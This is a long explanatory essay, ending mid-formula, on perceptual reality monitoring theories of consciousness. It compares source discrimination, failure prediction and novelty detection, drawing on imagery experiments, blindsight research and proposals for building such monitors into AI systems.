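Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) mainly requires source discrimination, which means distinguishing activity that the world is causing now from activity produced by noise, memory, expectation or imagination. This is neither failure prediction nor novelty detection. But descriptions of the theory also mention accuracy, so an engineer working from them could build a monitor that does any of the three.

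### One set of neurons, several causes

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) as a version of higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it. A first-order representation is about something in the world, such as a red dot, and a higher-order representation is about a first-order one. In PRM, the higher-order representation comes from a mechanism that checks the brain's own sensory signals.

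The brain needs this check because neurons that fire when a person sees an object can also fire when the object is absent, and the person should not then believe it is there. In Big Think's *The consciousness battle*, Lau points out that the neurons that fire when people see a cat also fire when they imagine or remember one, and sometimes fire more or less at random. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* gives further examples. Neurons that respond to faces can fire as fast spontaneously as they do when a face is present. When people hold objects in mind after a picture has gone, activity in their visual areas still carries information about what the objects were and where they were. Expecting a stimulus can activate its representation before it appears.

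Separate systems for perceiving and imagining would avoid confusion between the two, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that they would be wasteful. To find out whether a couch will fit through a door, people can imagine turning it, using what they have learned about how objects look as they move. A separate imagination system would need its own copy of all that knowledge, because a picture of the couch doesn't include how its appearance changes as it turns. Reusing the perceptual system avoids this duplication, but activity in that system is then not enough to tell whether there is a couch in the doorway.

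In *Looking ahead*, Fleming and Michel defend a related account of what reality monitoring is for. An animal that can see a long way has time to plan, and planning involves simulating what might happen. If the animal simulates a dog jumping over a fence, it has a good reason to move away from the fence, but it should not start to see the dog in mid-air. Fleming and Michel also suggest that the monitor helps the brain decide when to stop gathering evidence and settle on one interpretation of the scene. That decision depends on how good the evidence is, which is closer to a question of confidence than of source.

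In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig object that a system could perform all these functions without being conscious. If they are right, a machine with a reality monitor would not necessarily be conscious. Their objection does not settle what such a monitor has to do.

### From cues to beliefs

Michel calls the monitor the "discriminator". Some signals never reach it, because they are too weak or too brief, or because the brain has no suitable connection. The discriminator has to sort the rest by whether they come from outside or inside. The internal ones include random noise and top-down activity such as imagery.

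Michel thinks the most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far current activity rises above the usual level of noise. The monitor probably cannot track noise exactly throughout the perceptual system, so it has to rely on assumptions. Suppose the assumed noise in a group of neurons is 10 spikes a second, with a standard deviation of 2, and a faint light adds 6. The light then stands out by three standard deviations. If the assumption stays the same but the neurons become more excitable and noise rises to 14, noise alone will stand out by two standard deviations. If an injury instead lowers the noise to 4, the light will bring the total only to 10, and the monitor will classify it as noise. This is how Michel explains blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond to things they report not seeing.

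Signal strength is less useful for identifying vivid imagery, which can produce a strong signal without any stimulus. Cognitive control is another cue, since activity that changes with a person's intentions is more likely to be self-generated. But people also change what they see by moving their eyes, and some mental images are involuntary. Predictability also helps, because involuntary internal signals are usually less predictable than external ones.

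Dijkstra and colleagues consider sensory richness, as well as control, as a cue for telling imagination from perception. Imagined experiences can be less detailed than perceived ones. For example, someone who imagines the taste of tea-flavoured jelly may leave out the plate and even the shape of the jelly. They conclude that neither richness nor control separates imagination from perception in every case, so the brain needs a flexible process that weighs several cues. They also treat telling reality from noise and telling reality from imagination as different tasks, and suggest that the same circuits in the prefrontal cortex might do both.

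Michel proposes that the monitor's output works like a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of information rather than a copy of it. If the activity representing a red dot has the address 101, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". The monitor itself does not need to represent redness or dots. When the first output reaches the system that forms beliefs, that system follows the pointer, and the person becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot.

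This disposition can persist despite contrary knowledge. Michel imagines a robot that knows there is nothing red in front of it but still has the urge to believe that there is. In PRM, a representation is conscious when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to it. Without the pointer, the visual system may still represent the dot, but the person does not consciously see it.

Michel also suggests, more speculatively, that the brain reuses some of the monitor's computations to produce explicit confidence ratings. Confidence would then be a by-product of reality monitoring, so a good confidence score in a machine would not show that the machine had a reality monitor.

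### HOT-2 and the indicators around it

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turn theories of consciousness into lists of properties to look for in AI systems. Their working hypothesis is that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. One of the properties, HOT-2, is a monitor that separates reliable representations from noise. This is how they express the main condition in perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) and similar theories.

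HOT-1 requires perception modules that are noisy, or that the system can also drive from the top down or use to generate content. Butlin and colleagues include it because a monitor that sorts activity by source is useful only if there is more than one possible source. An ordinary image classifier does not meet this condition, because its weights are fixed after training and its activity then depends only on the picture. A perfect source discriminator would therefore accept the clear cat, the half-hidden cat, the fox and the ink drawing, since an external picture causes the activity in every case. Classifiers that randomly switch off some of their units during use are an exception, because they have internal noise.

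HOT-3 requires the system to be an agent with a general capacity to form beliefs and choose actions, and to be strongly disposed to update its beliefs in line with the monitor's output. An MSP threshold that sends doubtful scans to a doctor does not meet this condition, because it changes what the doctor does without updating any beliefs the classifier may have.

Butlin and colleagues sketch how a transformer could meet part of HOT-3. A transformer weights each piece of information by its relevance to the current computation. They propose multiplying this relevance by the monitor's "real" score, so a percept with a relevance of 0.6 and a score of 0.1 would get a weight of 0.06. Later stages of the network could not change the score, so the percepts would have the stubbornness that PRM predicts.

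### Source or accuracy?

Butlin and colleagues describe the monitor's job in two ways. In explaining HOT-1, they say its function is to "discriminate between different sources of activity in perceptual systems". In explaining HOT-3, they say its function is to find the states that are "accurate enough to be relied on". In everyday life, both descriptions usually pick out the same states, because what people see is mostly accurate and random activity seldom matches the scene. They can pick out different states when someone sees a real scene inaccurately or when random activity happens to match the scene.

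| Cause of the activity | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| The world now | a clear cat, seen as a cat | a half-hidden cat, taken for a dog |
| The system itself | a correct mental image of a cup, with eyes closed | a hallucinated cat |

A source discriminator should accept everything in the top row, and an accuracy monitor should accept everything in the left-hand column. The two should therefore give different results for the half-hidden cat and the imagined cup. Butlin and colleagues mention the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to people who know that they are equal. A monitor that accepts this appearance has made a mistake if its job is to judge accuracy, but it has worked correctly if its job is to identify the source, because the lines on the page are causing the activity.

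Conscious imagery is a problem for both descriptions, because people can consciously picture an apple without believing that one is in front of them. Butlin and colleagues describe two ways PRM could account for this. The monitor might classify imagery differently from perception, giving it a different feel, or imagery might produce a weak tendency to believe, which people easily override. In the first case, a single score from unreal to real may not be enough, because the monitor also has to separate conscious imagery from activity that never becomes conscious.

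Other writers on Lau's theory also disagree. *Sharing the World* (2025) describes the monitor's certificate of reality as an estimate of how accurate and precise the brain's model is. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) describes a mechanism that sorts sensory activity into noise and activity driven by stimulation, and adds that any assessment of Lau's claim depends on how one understands reality monitoring. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that trying to implement their indicators reveals ambiguities in them.

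### Training a second network

Butlin and colleagues outline an implementation of perceptual reality monitoring in which one network processes sensory data through a series of layers. A separate monitoring network for each layer takes that layer's activity as input and outputs the probability that the layer's representation is veridical, or true to the world. This favours describing the monitor's task as assessing accuracy, but what the monitoring networks learn depends on how an engineer trains them.

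The most direct way to train a monitor is on cases where the right answer is known, which closely resembles training an auxiliary network to predict failures. The difficulty is finding the right answer. Butlin and colleagues suggest comparing the representation with information from another sense, moving to check whether the object behaves as expected, or averaging noisy representations over time.

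Averaging trains a different monitor than the other two checks do. Suppose a cup is 8 cm wide, but the network's noisy estimates average 9 cm. Averaging would treat 9 cm as the true width, so the monitor would learn to accept the usual error and reject an estimate that happened to be right. It would become good at detecting noise, which is part of source discrimination, but would miss any error the network makes every time, such as this overestimate, which touching the cup could reveal.

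If no right answers are available, the monitor can learn to predict the next representation from earlier ones and give a low score when the prediction fails. A falling ball follows a predictable path, while a hallucination produced by random noise may not. This method is closest to novelty detection, but it compares each representation with what came just before rather than with the training data as a whole. It does not reliably find errors. If a network watching a video labels the half-hidden cat "dog" in every frame, the monitor can predict that representation and gives it a high score, but it may give a low score to a correct representation of a cat that suddenly jumps onto the table.

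Predictability can also mislead a monitor. Butlin and colleagues note that deliberate imagination may be very predictable, since someone who decides to picture a pink bear will then picture one. They therefore suggest the level of effortful control as another training signal. A monitor that learned from this signal would fit neither failure prediction nor novelty detection, because effortful control is evidence about where activity comes from, not about whether a label is right or an object is familiar.

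An engineer can also train the monitor using a world model, which specifies how hidden causes, such as a cat behind a blanket, produce sensory data. The first network proposes a cause $z$ for the data $x$, and the monitor uses the world model to assess that cause. Butlin and colleagues suggest generative flow networks, which perform approximate Bayesian inference and let the engineer train the inference network and the world model together.

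The resulting monitor could work like a failure predictor or a novelty detector, depending on which probability it computes. The posterior, $P(z \mid x) = P(x, z)/P(x)$, compares the proposed cause $z$ with other possible causes of the data $x$, as the top class probability does in failure prediction. The joint probability, $P(x, z)$, also falls when the data are unusual, as a density score does in novelty detection. The values below are invented and assume that cat and dog are the only possible causes.

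| Picture and proposed cause | Joint value for the proposed cause | Joint value for the rival | Posterior of the proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, "cat" | 0.0400 | 0.0010 | 0.98 |
| Half-hidden cat, "dog" | 0.0180 | 0.0120 | 0.60 |
| Ink drawing of a cat, "cat" | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.80 |

Thresholding the posterior at 0.7 rejects only the half-hidden cat, while thresholding the joint value at 0.01 rejects only the drawing. Butlin and colleagues ask for the probability that the representation is true, and the posterior is closer to that.

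Neither version distinguishes perception from imagination by source. Butlin and colleagues accept that if an imagination module produced sufficiently coherent activity, the world model would mark it as real, as it does with perception, and the system would consciously experience what it imagined. If the monitor's task were to identify the source of the activity, marking it as real would be a false alarm.

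### Gershman's adversarial account

Adversarial training is the only one of these methods that trains the monitor directly on the difference between external and internal activity. It comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator imitates real data and a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from the real data. In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Gershman (2019) proposes that the brain learns in a similar way and that perceptual experience corresponds to whatever the discriminator accepts as real.

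Gershman uses the example of patterned wallpaper. People seem to see its pattern in detail even at the edge of vision, where the eye supplies only coarse information. They may be equally certain that the wallpaper continues behind them, but they do not seem to see it there. Gershman concludes that how real something seems does not depend only on how strongly a person believes in it, and proposes that the brain's simulations of the edge of vision are good enough for the discriminator to classify them as real, while its simulations of what lies behind the head are not.

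This example is a problem for the view that the monitor's output is confidence in being right, because confidence can be high in both places. It also shows that a source discriminator can fail without causing a false belief about the world. The brain generates some of the detail at the edge of vision, so accepting that detail as real is a mistake about its source, even if it matches the wallpaper exactly.

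The discriminator receives pairs, each consisting of sensory data $x$ and a cause $z$. In a real pair, the data come from the world and the brain infers the cause. In a generated pair, the brain starts with a cause and simulates the data. Write $p_\text{real}(x,z)$ and $p_\text{gen}(x,z)$ for how densely each kind of pair occurs. The discriminator outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to maximise

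$$\mathbb{E}_\text{real}[\log D(x,z)] + \mathbb{E}_\text{gen}[\log(1 - D(x,z))],$$

while the generator is trained to make the same quantity as small as possible. For any one pair, the discriminator's best output maximises $p_\text{real}\log D + p_\text{gen}\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_\text{real}/D = p_\text{gen}/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(x,z) = \frac{p_\text{real}(x,z)}{p_\text{real}(x,z) + p_\text{gen}(x,z)}.$$

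Gershman's printed formula has the generator's distribution in the numerator, but for this objective the numerator has to be the density of real data with inferred causes.

If a pair is four times as common among real pairs as among generated ones, the best output is 0.8. The output is above 0.5 exactly when $p_\text{real}/p_\text{gen}$ is above 1. When half of all inputs are familiar, the best rule for novelty detection also checks whether a ratio of probabilities is above 1. The rules differ in the denominator, which describes unfamiliar inputs in novelty detection and the brain's own simulations in Gershman's discriminator.

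The discriminator and a novelty detector can therefore disagree. A vivid mental image of a cat is familiar in content, so a novelty detector might well accept it, but the discriminator should reject it. A fox seen for the first time is novel but real, so the discriminator should accept it. Whether it would is uncertain, because if neither perception nor imagination has ever produced a fox, both densities are zero and the formula is undefined, so the result depends on how the discriminator generalises from other animals.

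The discriminator also fails if the generator becomes so good that simulated pairs have exactly the same distribution as real ones, because $D^*$ is then 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), which also treats such a discriminator as a reality monitor, notes the same limit. This is a serious problem for a theory in which the monitor must keep working after learning has succeeded. But the wallpaper example suggests that the brain's generator never becomes perfect in every respect.

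Extra cues would also help the discriminator, which Gershman allows to use several sources of information. People distinguish memories of real events from imagined ones partly because memories of real events contain fewer traces of their own mental operations. Suppose a signal of deliberate control accompanies 90% of simulations and 10% of perceptions. Even with a perfect generator, the discriminator's best output would be 0.1 when the signal is present and 0.9 when it is absent.

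A discriminator trained only to detect simulations might miss random noise. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (2022) describes a model of sleep whose discriminator separates externally driven from internally generated cortical activity, and suggests that the brain could use such a discriminator to tell actual from imagined sensations. PRM must also account for spontaneous firing, working memory and expectation, which can all activate sensory neurons. An engineer could add examples of each to the training data, but the discriminator's best output would then depend on how common each kind was, just as the best novelty score depends on which novel inputs the engineer expects.

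## Do people's confidence and their sense of reality come apart?

People's confidence and their sense of reality tend to be wrong at the same time. When imagining a pattern leads people to report one that isn't there, they seem no less confident in the report. Yet in the same experiments, their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The two judgments may therefore share mechanisms without tracking the same facts.

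### Imagining a pattern while looking for it

*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether people notice when their imagery misleads them. Participants watched flickering noise for two seconds, and on half the trials a faint pattern of diagonal stripes gradually appeared in it. They answered whether the stripes were there, then moved a slider between "complete guess" and "absolutely certain". Depending on the block of trials, they also imagined the stripes they were looking for, stripes at right angles to those, or nothing. The first experiment included 102 people, and the second, a replication, included 111. Each person did 12 blocks of 24 trials.

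The analysis separates a person's sensitivity, or how well they tell stripes from noise, from their criterion, or how much evidence they need before they report stripes. The criterion is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the share of striped trials on which the person reports stripes, $F$ is the share of noise trials on which they do, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower criterion means more reports of stripes, both true and false.

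Imagining the same stripes lowered the criterion from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, with little change in sensitivity. These effects are small (0.32 and 0.22 standard deviations). For someone with the average values from the second experiment, false reports would rise from about 11% to 13% of noise trials, and correct reports from about 70% to 74% of striped trials. Imagining the other stripes made people less sensitive but did not significantly change their criterion. In the first experiment, the direct comparison between imagining the same and different stripes just missed significance (p = 0.0502), so it is less certain that the effect depends on what people imagine.

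### Why confidence did not expose the errors

People who knew that imagery was adding to what they saw should have trusted their reports of stripes less while imagining them. To work out what that would look like, Dijkstra and colleagues simulated people with and without this insight. Each simulated person had three cut-offs on a scale of signal strength.

| Condition | Confident "absent" below | "Present" above | Confident "present" above |
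|---|---|---|---|
| No imagery | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Imagery, no insight | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Imagery, full insight | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Without imagery, a person who receives a signal of 0.9 answers "present" hesitantly. With imagery and no insight, all three cut-offs fall by the same amount, so the person answers "present" confidently to the same signal. With imagery and full insight, the confidence cut-offs don't move, so the person still answers "present" hesitantly.

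With full insight, the upper confidence cut-off would be 0.4 further from the middle cut-off than the lower one is. The real participants showed differences of −0.07 and −0.14, and the upper limits of the 95% intervals were only 0.22 and 0.15, so their confidence cut-offs seem to have moved with the detection cut-off. However, a direct comparison of each cut-off with and without imagery was too imprecise to establish this on its own. In the first experiment, the interval for the change in the upper distance ran from −0.30 to 0.28, which includes the −0.2 that full insight predicts in the simulation. Partial insight also remains possible.

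The raw confidence ratings were inconclusive in the first experiment. In the second, people were about 0.2 standard deviations more confident in their "present" answers when they were imagining the same stripes, whereas they should have been less confident if they had insight. In both experiments, people also gave "present" answers faster when they were imagining the same stripes.

Confidence predicted errors about as well with imagery as without it. The researchers estimated how much of the information behind each yes-or-no answer also reached the confidence rating, where 1 means all of it. The intervals lay between about 0.4 and 0.7 in every condition, with no significant differences. But confidence did not drop to reflect the extra false reports, and anyone who checked only how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones would have missed this.

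The experiment is limited because its question, whether there was a grating on the screen, was already about reality. The slider therefore recorded people's confidence in a reality judgment, rather than in a separate judgment such as which way the stripes ran. The result shows that confidence was a poor check on people's sense of reality, but not that the two are the same ability. People could also have taken the question to be about either what they saw or what they believed. Dijkstra and colleagues cite an experiment on a visual illusion in which people reported both. People corrected for the illusion when reporting what they believed but not when reporting what they saw, and their confidence followed whichever judgment they were making.

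When asked afterwards, participants had some awareness of their bias. In the second experiment, they rated the effect of imagining the same stripes at 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant it made them more likely to report stripes. But people who reported a larger effect had not reliably shown a larger one (the correlation was 0.12), and their ratings did not correlate significantly with their confidence during the task. They may have been reasoning about what imagery generally does instead of noticing its effect on particular trials.

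People can also know that an experience is unreal without that knowledge changing the experience. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate because of impaired sight, generally know that the hallucinations are unreal. A lucid dream may feel real even though the dreamer knows it is a dream. These cases separate the sense of reality from considered belief more clearly than the stripes experiments do.

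### A threshold for reality

Signal strength could explain why confidence and the sense of reality go wrong together. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) tested this in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. They gave each participant only one critical trial, because people who know that real stimuli may appear start looking for them, which changes how they interpret their imagery.

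Participants imagined diagonal stripes while watching noise and rated how vivid the image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, real stripes faded in, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or the other way. The researchers then asked whether there had been stripes on the screen. The final sample had 272 people. Among those who imagined stripes with the same tilt as the real ones, 41% judged the stripes real, compared with 25% of those who imagined the other tilt. In the first group, people who answered "real" had rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't, at 3.1 compared with 2.2.

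These results contradict a 1910 experiment in which Mary Cheves West Perky secretly projected faint pictures of objects where people were imagining them. Her participants took the pictures for their own imagination. If people generally attribute what they see to their imagination when it matches what they intend to imagine, the first group should have answered "real" less often.

Dijkstra and Fleming propose instead that the brain adds the two signals together and compares the total with a threshold:

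$$\text{judge real if } V + \alpha X > T,$$

where $V$ is the strength of the imagery, $X$ the strength of the stimulus, $\alpha$ the weight on the stimulus and $T$ the threshold. Suppose $T$ is 2.5 and $\alpha$ is 1. Imagery of 2.0 and matching stripes of 1.0 add up to 3.0, so the person judges the stripes real. If the imagined stripes tilt the other way, the strengths do not combine and neither reaches the threshold.

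Participants might have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real stripes instead of their imagery. To rule this out, a second experiment showed 339 people only noise on the last trial. Forty people still reported stripes, and they had rated their imagery at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.3 for the others.

A single fixed threshold explains one finding less well. In the first experiment, people who mistook matching real stripes for imagination had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than people who judged the stripes correctly. With a fixed threshold, stronger imagery should have made them more likely to judge the stripes real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a good threshold, so people with vivid imagery may set theirs too high or too low.

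If signal strength drives both confidence and the sense of reality, imagery can make a false report more likely and more confident. But the two judgments should differ when a signal is strong but ambiguous. Someone who sees an animal half hidden under a blanket in good light can be sure that it is real but unsure whether it is a cat or a dog.

Strength is unlikely to be the only cue. The review *Imagery* points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, so plausibility must matter too.

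### What the brain scans add

Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the combined signal in a brain-imaging study published in 2025. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails* reports that 26 people searched for faint patterns while imagining the same pattern or a different one. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, predicted whether they would report a real pattern, even on trials without one. When they reported one, activity in the anterior insula rose along with activity in the fusiform gyrus. Fleming, the senior author, noted that earlier research had linked frontal areas including the anterior insula to metacognition, the ability to think about one's own mind.

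This overlap suggests that confidence and reality judgments may share a computation, but it does not show that they do, because one region can take part in several computations. The scans also show only correlation. Dijkstra told Scientific American (*How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*) that the team hopes to test causation by stimulating the fusiform gyrus, which is technically very difficult. In the title of their commentary on the study, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, Nakamura and Lau (2025) treat judging reality as a kind of self-monitoring that involves more than rating one's own accuracy.

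The earlier 2023 paper also reanalysed scans of 35 people who had rated either how vivid an imagined object was or how visible a briefly shown one was. Both ratings tracked activity in the same three frontal regions, including the anterior insula. A program trained to recognise high ratings of one kind recognised high ratings of the other with only 52% to 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The shared code therefore accounts for very little of what the scans measured.

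Researchers disagree about whether the brain also has a separate signal for reality. Lau's theory posits a dedicated signal, while in Fleming's theory vividness is the main cue. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *How does your brain know what's real?*. They reanalysed two sets of scans and found candidate regions in the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes that seem to distinguish perception from imagination whatever the content, but they have yet to test whether this difference is independent of vividness. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses an experiment with single-neuron recordings, in which a decoder distinguished perceived objects from imagined ones using only a few neurons in the visual system. Those neurons therefore carry enough information to identify the source, but it is again unclear whether the decoder relied on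 something other than vividness. A dedicated signal would allow confidence and the sense of reality to differ even for equally strong signals.

### Equal accuracy, different reports of seeing

Other research asks whether people can be equally accurate in two conditions but aware of the stimulus more often in one. Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that fitted around its outline. They named the shape and then reported whether they had seen it or guessed. They were about equally accurate when the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but they reported guessing more often at 33 milliseconds.

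In brain scans, part of the prefrontal cortex was more active in the condition with more reports of seeing. According to extracts in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006), activity in the parietal cortex differed between right and wrong answers but not between the two conditions. This suggests that accuracy and awareness depend partly on different regions.

Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, replicated the behavioural result with 30 students but explained it differently. At the short delay, the shape and mask fuse into one image, with four small black triangles left at the gaps. People can work out the shape from the triangles without seeing its outline. At the long delay, they see the shape itself. They may have been right to deny seeing the shape at the short delay, but then the conditions differed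 in visual evidence as well as in awareness.

In a second experiment, 22 observers had to find a missing dot, a task in which fusing the images gave no extra clue. In each of two pairs of delays, the two delays produced equal accuracy and about equal reports of seeing. In a further experiment with 11 observers, changing "if you actually saw the target" to "if you think that you saw the target" raised the number of "seen" reports without affecting accuracy. Jannati and Di Lollo still accept that the effect Lau and Passingham were looking for could exist.

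Balsdon and Azzopardi also replicated the original experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and attribute its result to response bias, meaning how readily people choose one answer over another. The effect disappeared when they measured accuracy with a task that removes this bias, and also when they derived both accuracy and awareness from confidence ratings. But the second test assumes confidence is a good measure of awareness. If someone can be confident about a shape they inferred but did not see, the test would not distinguish inferring from seeing.

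In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel questions whether researchers should match performance or signal strength at all. He compares it to studying the effects of height while controlling for bone length, which makes no sense because taller people just are people with longer bones. Michel and Lau reply that consciousness and signal strength don't always go together, as in blindsight, but Schwitzgebel finds this too simple.

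### What blindsight separates

People with blindsight, who deny seeing things in part of their visual field, can often guess correctly what is there, in some cases more than 80% of the time. *A little history goes a long way* describes how Larry Weiskrantz gave patients "commentary keys" to press after each forced choice, to record whether they had seen the stimulus as well as whether they were right.

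Blindsight is better evidence that awareness can separate from accuracy than that it can separate from confidence. Patients who believe they are guessing report no experience and have low confidence, so neither judgment reflects what their visual system has detected. Jannati and Di Lollo mention a study by Kanai and colleagues that hints at a clearer split between confidence and awareness. It found evidence of metacognition about visual stimuli without conscious awareness of them.

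Even the standard description of blindsight is disputed. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that patients have faint experiences but are reluctant to report them. A cautious patient may answer "no" when asked whether there was a light, yet do well when forced to choose which of two places it appeared in. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, tested one patient both ways and found that his response criterion differed between the tasks.

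In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but a third experiment suggested that GR had severely degraded conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear when researchers use graded scales, which let people report a weak experience instead of just "seen" or "not seen".

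Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that a change in criterion can be part of perception and not just a reluctance to report seeing something. They accept that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's visual sensitivity would predict. Better measurements may not settle this disagreement. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that researchers first need to agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness. If a reality monitor operates through the criterion, then correcting for the criterion removes what Lau's theory is about.

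### Do unfamiliar things seem less real?

The imagery experiments provide little evidence about novelty, because participants saw and imagined the same simple stripes throughout. The squares and diamonds in Lau and Passingham's study were familiar too. None of these studies tested whether people see unfamiliar objects less consciously, or whether a familiarity signal can change while confidence stays the same.

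*UnReal?*, a virtual reality experiment, comes closer. People rated how real a scene seemed after the researchers altered its appearance, for example by making it grainier, stretching it or enlarging it. Average ratings fell from 75 for the unaltered scene to about 10 for the most enlarged version. All six kinds of alteration lowered ratings, though tilting the scene had a smaller effect than the others.

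An unusual appearance can therefore make a scene seem less real, but the ratings do not show why. People may have lost the sense that the scene was present, or they may simply have noticed that it differed from an ordinary one and called that "unreal". The changes also made the scene less plausible, not just less familiar, and unfamiliarity alone need not make something seem unreal. Someone who finds a beetle of an unknown species on a windowsill has no trouble accepting that it is there.

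Plausibility may matter more than familiarity. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant probably won't think it is real, because people know that pink elephants do not exist. A grey elephant looks familiar but is just as implausible in a living room. Her group was running an experiment on the effect of context.

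## Which task comes closer to judging that a representation can be trusted?

Failure prediction comes closer, because trusting a representation means relying on it to be true, and novelty detection does not test for truth. But a perfect failure predictor would reject visual illusions, which people consciously see. If a reality monitor only has to separate sensory noise from real stimulation, novelty detection could come closer, as long as it detects unusual internal states rather than unusual objects.

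### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

A representation can be trustworthy because it is accurate, because it is familiar, or because the world is causing it now. Failure prediction tests whether the representation matches the world, novelty detection tests whether it resembles earlier ones, and source discrimination tests whether it has a present cause in the world. None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, when a stopped clock happens to show the right time, its reading is accurate and its hands are in a familiar position, but the current time did not cause them to be there.

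An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and so can the internal state it produces. A stranger's face is a new input, but it may produce ordinary activity in the visual system because its features are common. Someone's own front door is a familiar input, but their visual system can be in an unusual state when they look at it while dazzled by a low sun. Many novelty detectors for image classifiers measure how unusual the network's features are, but researchers score these detectors on how well they identify new inputs.

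Like Butlin and colleagues, Michel shifts between accuracy and source when describing PRM. Michel first says that the monitor separates activity that reliably indicates the presence of a feature from activity that does not, which concerns accuracy. Michel then says that its main function is to stop internally generated signals from having the effects that externally caused ones should have, which concerns source. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* says that the monitor tags a sensory state as reflecting "real-world truth". Dijkstra and colleagues define reality monitoring by source alone, as telling internally triggered imagination from externally triggered reality. Phillips and Brown, in *In Consciousness We Trust*, a review of Lau's book of the same name, describe a narrower task, roughly that of deciding whether sensory activity is noise or comes from stimulation.

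Teng's philosophical paper *A metacognitive account of phenomenal force* combines accuracy and source. Phenomenal force is the feeling that an experience shows how things really are. Teng proposes that it arises only if source monitoring judges that the experience probably comes from "the external stimulus that makes the experience veridical" (accurate). Suppose someone hallucinates a cat on the sofa and, by coincidence, a real cat is lying there behind a cushion. The hallucination is accurate, but the cat did not cause it. A monitor that worked perfectly by Teng's standard would reject the hallucination, though one that checked only accuracy would accept it.

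### Six cases

| Case | Accurate? | Familiar input? | Typical internal state? | World causing it now? | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coat on a door, taken for a person in dim light | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A pangolin, seen clearly for the first time | yes | no | partly | yes | yes |
| A vivid hallucination of a friend's face | no | no input | yes | no | yes |
| Spontaneous firing of face-selective neurons | no | no input | only briefly | no | no |
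| The Müller-Lyer illusion | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A correct blindsight response to a light | yes | yes | perhaps not | yes | no |

The entries come from applying the definitions to each case, not from experiments. The last column follows the usual description of each case, which Phillips disputes for blindsight.

A typical internal state fits the last column best. This would be a good reason to equate the monitor's task with novelty detection only if the monitor never made mistakes, and PRM explains some conscious states as mistakes by the monitor. Michel, for example, says that a monitor produces a conscious hallucination when it takes noise for a reliable signal. A test for typical states matches human experience of the hallucinated face only because the test would make the same mistake.

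A more informative test is which outcomes in the last column each account must treat as mistakes. If the monitor's task is to judge accuracy, it is wrong about the coat, the hallucination, the illusion and blindsight, whereas if its task is to identify the source, it is wrong only about the hallucination and blindsight. Michel has independent explanations for both kinds of failure. This favours identifying the source as the monitor's task, although six hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

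A perfect monitor of accuracy and a perfect monitor of source would give different results only for the coat and the Müller-Lyer lines, where a real object looks different from how it is. A test of whether a state is typical would give a different result from the source monitor for the hallucination, and possibly for the pangolin, the spontaneous firing and blindsight.

### What beliefs need

The output of PRM's monitor shapes beliefs, and beliefs are useful mainly when they are true, so accuracy is a natural standard for judging the monitor. Someone who mistakes a coat for a burglar and calls the police is acting on a false belief, and the fact that a real coat caused the belief doesn't make it more useful.

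A monitor that rejected every inaccurate state would make source discrimination mostly unnecessary. Hallucinations, spontaneous firing and mental images nearly always misrepresent what is in front of the person, so the monitor would reject nearly all of them without having to identify where they came from. Failure prediction in the strict sense is not a complete check on accuracy, because every test input is a real picture of a familiar kind. It would need an extension like the one Guérin and colleagues made when they also counted errors on novel inputs.

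The same evidence can also bear on both accuracy and source. Michel argues that a monitor which tracks how far activity rises above noise is, in effect, tracking how well the perceptual system can tell things apart. Signal detection theory makes the connection precise. Suppose a light raises the activity of some neurons by $d$ standard deviations of the noise, and the light is present half the time. The best rule for reporting the light is right with probability

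$$\Phi(d/2),$$

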